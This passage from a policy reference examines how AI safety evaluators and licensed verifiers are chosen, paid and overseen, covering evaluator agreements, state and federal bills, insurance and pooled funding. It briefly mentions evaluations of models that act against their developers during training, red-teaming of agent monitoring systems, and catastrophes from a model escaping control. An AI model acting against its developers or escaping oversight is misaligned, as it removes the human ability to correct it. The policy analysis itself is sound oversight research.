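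Under the November agreements, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also means that if OpenAI won't confirm a single employee's warning and no documents support it, the report can't reveal what the warning was.

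### The six questions applied to AI

The six questions from the first section give quite different answers for the two markets.

| | Hiring audits in New York | Frontier evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier? | The employer or the tool's vendor | The developer, which also has to agree to the scope |
| Who pays? | The employer or the vendor | METR's donors pay its staff, some others accept fees, and developers supply much of the computing |
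| How easily do clients switch? | Freely, for each new audit | Freely, and they can also do without |
| How do errors come to light? | Rarely, since nobody routinely repeats the calculation | Through incidents, leaks or a later evaluator |
| What does a failed certifier lose? | Perhaps clients, but no license | Donors, staff and reputation, but no license |
| Can relying parties tell strict from lax? | Hardly, since all use the same formula and only summaries are public | Partly, from published methods and disagreements, but redactions hide much of the evidence |

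AI audits and evaluations have no rule for developers who switch providers. A developer can leave one evaluator for another without telling anyone why, and the reason can stay private unless the first evaluator's contract lets it speak. In other industries, a European manufacturer that moves to the notified body ITC has to disclose an earlier rejection, and a forest manager has to correct major violations before changing certifier.

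The usual risk in frontier evaluation, however, is that the developer will stop inviting any evaluators. METR's footnote describes this risk and does not mention rival evaluators. Forest certification had a similar limit, because stricter audits would eventually drive forest managers out of a voluntary scheme. Competition between evaluators would matter more if a law made evaluation compulsory, because a developer that could not opt out would have a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

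Competition among the developers may even have improved the terms. Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI's 2026 agreements give evaluators more freedom than its 2025 contracts did. But public attention to the Hugging Face incident and the White House Accord probably contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from competition.

Most evaluators also work on separate subjects, and an evaluation of biological risk cannot replace one of deception. This limits developers' ability to shop for a lenient evaluator, but it also means that a second evaluator rarely checks a result. METR's and Apollo's assessments at OpenAI overlap somewhat, since both concern models that act against their developer's wishes during training. If they reach different conclusions about the same training run, readers will have something like a second check, although OpenAI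 chose both evaluators.

Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum conditions. Transluce will document the terms of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If enough evaluators refused to work below such a minimum, a developer would have to go outside the group to get easier terms. IACS's common rules work similarly for ships.

### Evidence of leniency and shopping

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer dropping an evaluator for being strict and hiring a milder one. METR's experience with its two main clients points the other way. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after METR criticized its risk report. OpenAI provided more data after METR pointed out gaps, and signed a further agreement with it in November. METR staff had also spent three weeks attacking each company's system for monitoring its own agents, at Anthropic in March and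 at OpenAI in October, and reported publicly that they had found new vulnerabilities both times.

There is less evidence of leniency, and it is more indirect. It consists of METR's admission that its relationships affected some judgment calls, the client's influence over the scope of the OpenAI inquiry, and the high impact ratios in New York's posted audits. None of these shows that an evaluator reached a conclusion it did not believe. A narrow scope can produce a reassuring report without dishonesty. TÜV India's audit of the Rana Plaza factory, for example, applied a code that did not cover the building.

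This record includes only developers that chose to give evaluators access and let them publish. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could commission a private review, or none, and would not appear in a list of published reports.

The lack of reported scandals is weak evidence that AI assessments are strict enough, because the market is so young. PIP's auditors visited for about ten years while it was selling fraudulent implants, and most of the access that frontier evaluators now have is only weeks or months old. If five of the ten assessments on METR's list had been too lenient, and each of those had a 20 percent chance of being exposed by now (the figure in the first section's example), the chance that none had been exposed would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

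## Laws and proposals for licensed AI verifiers

Several laws and bills from 2026 would have governments approve private verifiers, and some would require developers to hire one. How well these measures resist a race to the bottom depends on who chooses the verifiers, who pays them, who checks their work and what they lose if they fail.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known argument for competing verifiers is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that governments cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that leaving the rules to industry lets companies make value judgments that voters should make. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires AI companies to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a client in such a market.

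Private regulators could write rules and punish violations as a government agency does, but Hadfield and Clark mainly want them to invent new methods. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of accidents. Hadfield and Clark expect engineers to leave AI companies and found private regulators if there is money to be made. A regulator could hold licenses in several countries, so that a company could satisfy all of those countries through one regulator even if they disagreed about the rules.

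The proposals rely mainly on licensing to prevent a race to the bottom. Companies compare regulators on cost and efficiency, but every regulator must achieve the outcomes the government sets, so in theory none can win clients by being lax. Governments would check the results, for instance by auditing random transactions at the banks that one regulator oversees, and would suspend or revoke the licenses of regulators with poor results.

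This safeguard works only if the government can measure the outcome. Fraudulent payments and car accidents happen often enough to measure, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose each client of a careful regulator has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of a lax one has a 1 percent chance. If the lax regulator has five clients for five years, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent. If the careful regulator's clients also cause none, the government's figures would show no difference between the two regulators.

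To address the risk that people use AI models to make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose an expert panel that would license testing firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to such misuse. The panel would keep revising what counts as high confidence. The license would depend on the panel's opinion of a firm's methods, and firms could still compete by applying those methods less thoroughly than promised.

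Hadfield and Clark would also limit a regulator's market share if necessary and make it easy for companies to switch. A limit on market share makes the threat of revocation more believable, since it is hard to close a regulator that half an industry depends on. Easy switching is riskier because, although it puts pressure on slow and expensive regulators, it also helps companies leave strict ones. Ship and forest certification have transfer rules for this reason. A government could allow companies to leave at any time as long as their unresolved safety problems carried over to the new regulator.

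They expect competing regulators to expose one another's cheating, and point out that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The second advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than regulators. They acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market. They also warn that the scheme fails if governments do not invest in oversight. Their examples are the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose oversight of Boeing was underfunded before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

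### A safe harbor that clients can lose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a licensed private body would certify a developer and audit it every year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbor from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

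Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also argues that if lawsuits governed AI development, judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards.

Ball's safeguard against a race to the bottom gives clients a reason to avoid lax certifiers. If the government revokes a certifier's license for negligence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier would save it $2 million a year. The developer does better with a strict certifier if the lenient one's annual chance of losing its license is more than 4 percentage points higher. Suppliers seeking kosher certification have a similar reason to avoid lax certifiers, because other certifiers can reject a lax certifier's approval.

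However, the government might hesitate to revoke a certifier's license if most frontier developers used it, because revocation would expose much of the industry to lawsuits and all of those developers would lobby against it. Ball calls the mechanism a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. A somewhat too lenient certifier would probably keep its license, and clients who expected this would have little to fear from choosing it.

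The safe harbor also removes one way of discovering certifiers' mistakes. Lawsuits over misuse can force a developer to hand over internal documents, which may show that its certifier overlooked something. With fewer lawsuits, the government would have to find more of these failures itself.

### A simulation of verifiers' incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates a regulatory market with 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators to study how a government should pay the regulators. The companies race to develop a valuable AI system, and a company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Regulators choose between high-quality oversight, which costs them more but catches many unsafe companies, and low-quality oversight, which catches none. Companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

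Companies in this model can see how much effort a regulator makes before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some never are, and the rest are safe only if their regulator is good enough to catch them being unsafe. This last group makes regulation worthwhile.

To illustrate the simulation's main result, suppose high quality costs a regulator 1, the government pays 2 for each company, and companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

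| How the government pays | High-quality regulator earns | Low-quality regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| A flat payment | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| A "vigilant" payment, withheld if the regulator missed unsafe behavior | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

The flat payment fails because a low-quality regulator also receives it and saves the cost of high-quality regulation. The bounty fails because a good regulator deters unsafe behavior and then has nothing to catch. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Only the vigilant payment makes high quality more profitable than low quality.

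The vigilant payment requires the government to learn what a regulator missed. If it finds out with probability q, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment of g with probability 1 − q. High quality is then more profitable when g − 1 > (1 − q) × g, that is, when q > 1/g. With a payment of 2, the government has to discover more than half of the failures. Doubling the payment would lower that threshold to a quarter, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to overregulation, where regulators slow down companies whose AI poses little risk. They still found that private regulators balanced safety and speed better than direct government regulation did when the risks were uncertain.

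The simulation matches companies with regulators, so it cannot show whether companies would cause a race to the bottom by shopping for lenient regulators. A high-quality regulator that succeeds in the simulation could still lose its clients in a real market. The 2026 measures also let developers choose and pay their verifiers, whereas in the simulation the government pays.

### What the state laws require

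The table compares two state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that sets up two levels of review.

| | California, SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Signed 9 September 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Yes, with reports at least every six months |
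| What does the verifier assess? | Risks of an AI system or model | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, among licensed verifiers |
| Who can remove a bad one? | A state agency | No licensing body | No licensing body | The Commerce Department |

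California's law began as SB 813, a bill closer to Ball's proposal. It would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay AI Frontiers published in August. The essay reported that the bill had failed, but a version without the shield became law the next month. Fathom sponsored the bill. The nonprofit turned Ball's idea into model legislation, and he was a fellow there.

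California's SB 813 tries to create a recognized profession of AI auditors, with standards and penalties for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June version, explains that several earlier attempts to require AI audits failed because industry groups objected that no such profession existed. The June version would have set up a seven-member commission to set standards, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every use of AI. The final law gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

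The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how they can lose that status, for instance because of misleading reports or conflicts of interest. A developer may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. An IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require a second assessment by another IVO, and a developer that dislikes one IVO's conclusions can hire another without telling anyone.

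Developers do not have to use an IVO, so demand will come mainly from the audit's value to them. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the injured person's lawyers can argue that the audit was superficial. This gives developers some reason to choose a rigorous IVO, which they would not have if any certificate guaranteed protection.

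Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate rules for California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

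Illinois made audits compulsory but limited what they check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore make its audit easy by writing vague promises, even if the auditor is strict. The center quotes one such promise, "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that a developer had broken it. The code for TÜV India's audit of the Rana Plaza factory limited that audit in a similar way.

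The Illinois law still gives outsiders more information than they had before. Auditors must be given the access they need. Their report must describe important departures from the framework, name the people who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Developers publish only a summary, but state officials can see the full report. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the law, while several technology trade groups opposed it. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the final law after months of negotiations in which industry had much influence.

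AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot, and that their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. The limit of five makes it easier for the state to supervise every IVO closely, but it still lets a developer compare several.

### The small role of notified bodies in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the developers of most high-risk AI systems, including software that screens job applicants, assess the systems themselves. A notified body, the kind of private certifier that approves medical devices, has to assess certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the developer has not fully applied the official standards. AI inside a medical device or another regulated product goes through the assessment that already applies to that product.

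The Act offers some protection against shopping. A developer must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. The Act originally scheduled most high-risk rules for August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products for August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

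Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the code requires independent outside evaluations only if the developer can find qualified evaluators, and Meta did not sign it. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation.

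### The FRONTIER Act's two levels of review

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed of these measures. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, after he and Representative Lori Trahan published an earlier draft with a different title.

The compliance audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. But the government would set minimum requirements for the framework, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising little. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

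Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and involves, for instance, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

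That definition leaves a lot to judgment, and each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a license. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate and would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments. Above that minimum, IVOs could compete on their methods and on how strictly they apply them. They would also decide how often to report, as long as they did so at least every six months.

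### Reports to the government and loss of license

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a finished report from the government. The developer could still press the IVO to soften its findings while it wrote the report. In most of the markets in this reference, the certifier reports to its client first, and the client may be able to suppress an unwelcome result.

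The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the IVO another seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model. An IVO that changed its mind about a favorable report would have seven days to submit a new one.

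The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This would allow the kind of re-check that exposed false reports in Gujarat, but the bill does not require re-checks to be regular or to be done by a different IVO. Having another IVO re-check a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would be a stronger deterrent because any assessment might be checked.

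The bill's closest equivalent to the vigilant payment is its rule for revoking licenses. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO proved that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The government could apply this rule without waiting for a disaster if it examined the models.

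The rule gives IVOs a reason to find problems, but also a reason to protect themselves by listing many minor recommendations. If every report contained 100 warnings, an IVO could usually point to one that covered a later failure, and readers would struggle to tell which warnings were serious. The Under Secretary could limit this tactic by strictly enforcing the requirement that the recommended remedy be adequate.

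The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules, but no comparable fine for IVOs. The main penalty for an IVO is losing its license, which may be hard to impose if there are few IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO until one year after the government licenses the first one with capacity for a client, so a shortage would delay the whole system.

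### Immunity for verifiers

Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. If an AI system caused $10 billion in property damage without hurting anyone, the property owners could not sue the IVO, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger.

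This protects certifiers much more than the law French courts applied to the certifiers of the *Erika* and the PIP implants. In the first section's example, if a certifier with competitors no longer faces the penalty of 15, it does better by selling the false certificate unless the chance of exposure rises from 20 to about 27 percent.

There is a case for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A verifier with $50 million in assets could not pay for a $10 billion disaster, and the threat of bankruptcy might keep careful firms out of the market. These are reasons to limit damages rather than remove liability entirely, since a verifier that might have to pay $50 million would still have a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith auditors only if they follow best practices, and warn against leaving a gap in liability.

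### No rule on changing verifiers

The bill's provisions on verification do not limit when a developer may change IVOs. The Under Secretary would have both IVOs' reports and could notice that a developer had left after a critical one. But the developer would not have to fix the problems first or explain why it was leaving, as a shipowner must when moving a ship between European classification societies. The Under Secretary may issue other rules needed to run the licensing system, which could perhaps include a rule on transfers.

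A developer's threat to leave an IVO would be strong because there would be so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it pays more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. To stay below 15 percent, an auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there may be hardly more than seven very large frontier developers for all IVOs to share. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that auditors could also take on other clients.

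Each year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entering the market and their independence from the AI industry. The bill does not require it to compare how strictly IVOs judge similar problems or to report which developers have changed IVOs. That information would be the best early evidence of a race to the bottom, and the Under Secretary would already have many of the reports needed to compile it.

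The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own new rules on catastrophic-risk audits, and names the Illinois law among its targets. A single national system would prevent developers from shopping among states for lenient rules, but it would also prevent stricter states from correcting a weak federal rule.

### Insurance and pooled funding

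Critics of these measures often object that developers choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers would replace this arrangement with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated a developer's risk, so it would have a reason to hire strict assessors and charge risky developers more. Brundage and colleagues also think having insurers pay for verification deserves particular attention.

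However, an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it has to cover. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and its policy pays up to $500 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5 million, so it would spend far less on prevention than the risk to the public would justify. Insurers also compete for clients, and one that charged too little might not find out for years. Some have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests they find these risks hard to price.

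An insurance system also depends on courts holding developers responsible for harm, so Ball's objections to lawsuits would apply to it, and his safe harbor would remove many of the claims that insurers would otherwise cover. Life insurers' use of private credit ratings is another warning, because they had a reason to welcome generous ratings that lowered the capital they had to hold.

Under pooled funding, a regulator or an independent body would collect money from all developers and pay the verifiers, so clients would not pay their verifiers directly and insurers would not be needed. The California committee's analysis quotes a policy framework in which Anthropic recommended government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent. If each very large developer paid 0.1 percent of its AI spending, it would contribute at least $10 million over three years, or about $3.3 million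 a year. Six such developers would provide at least $20 million a year.

A common fund does not prevent shopping if developers still choose their verifiers, because verifiers would still want to be chosen. The Gujarat experiment combined pooled payment with random assignment and re-checks, so it could not show how well pooled payment would have worked alone. An industry-run fund might also favor friendly verifiers. Assigning verifiers to developers would weaken the incentive Hadfield and Clark rely on, because a verifier could no longer win more clients with a better method. The fund could restore some of that incentive by paying for new methods separately.

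Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is too little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They wanted progress toward a payment model by the end of 2026, before the present system became too established to change. None of the American measures described here requires a common fund or assigns verifiers.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Because it would be private, it might hire experts and revise its methods faster than a government department. The paper's contributors include Ball and people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations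 that such a body might supervise.

A body that audits the verifiers could inspect a sample of their files for skipped tests or misreported results before any disaster happened. Like any accreditor, it would need oversight too. Its budget and staff would limit how many files it could inspect, and if most of its experts came from AI companies, it could become too close to the industry.

Brundage and colleagues also want to make differences between audits visible. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor can check for itself rather than take on trust. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the fourth would rule out serious deception by the developer. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the third and fourth infeasible today. These levels would help an insurer see that one audit went deeper than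 another, though two auditors at the same level could still differ in how strictly they judged the evidence.

They would add standard contracts to make shopping for favorable auditors harder, and waiting periods before staff could move between auditors and AI companies. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what was missing. This would make hiding evidence less useful, but unless every auditor had to follow the same rule, a developer could still look for one willing to accept its excuse.

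### Public evaluators

A government could avoid competition among verifiers by doing the evaluations itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and computer security at nuclear power plants. Public bodies were more involved where risks to outsiders were high and uncertain, information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They were also more involved in industries dominated by a few companies.

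Frontier AI has most of these characteristics, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine companies' management and security and test models from the outside. Developers could still shop around for an auditor for the private part of the assessment, but not for the tests of the most dangerous capabilities.

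The study shows who audits each industry but does not show which arrangement prevents more harm. Public bodies may be involved in dangerous industries because voters expect it, whether or not they do the work better. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could hire enough top engineers, or that public employees would have the incentives to invent new testing methods. A government can also be lenient, for example because it wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

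Governments would still need their own experts to judge whether private verifiers' methods work, as Hadfield and Clark accept. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues put the specialized workforce for frontier safety evaluation, public and private, at probably only a few hundred people, more than 100 of whom worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. Licensed verifiers, their overseers, public evaluators and the developers being checked would all have to recruit from this small group at first.
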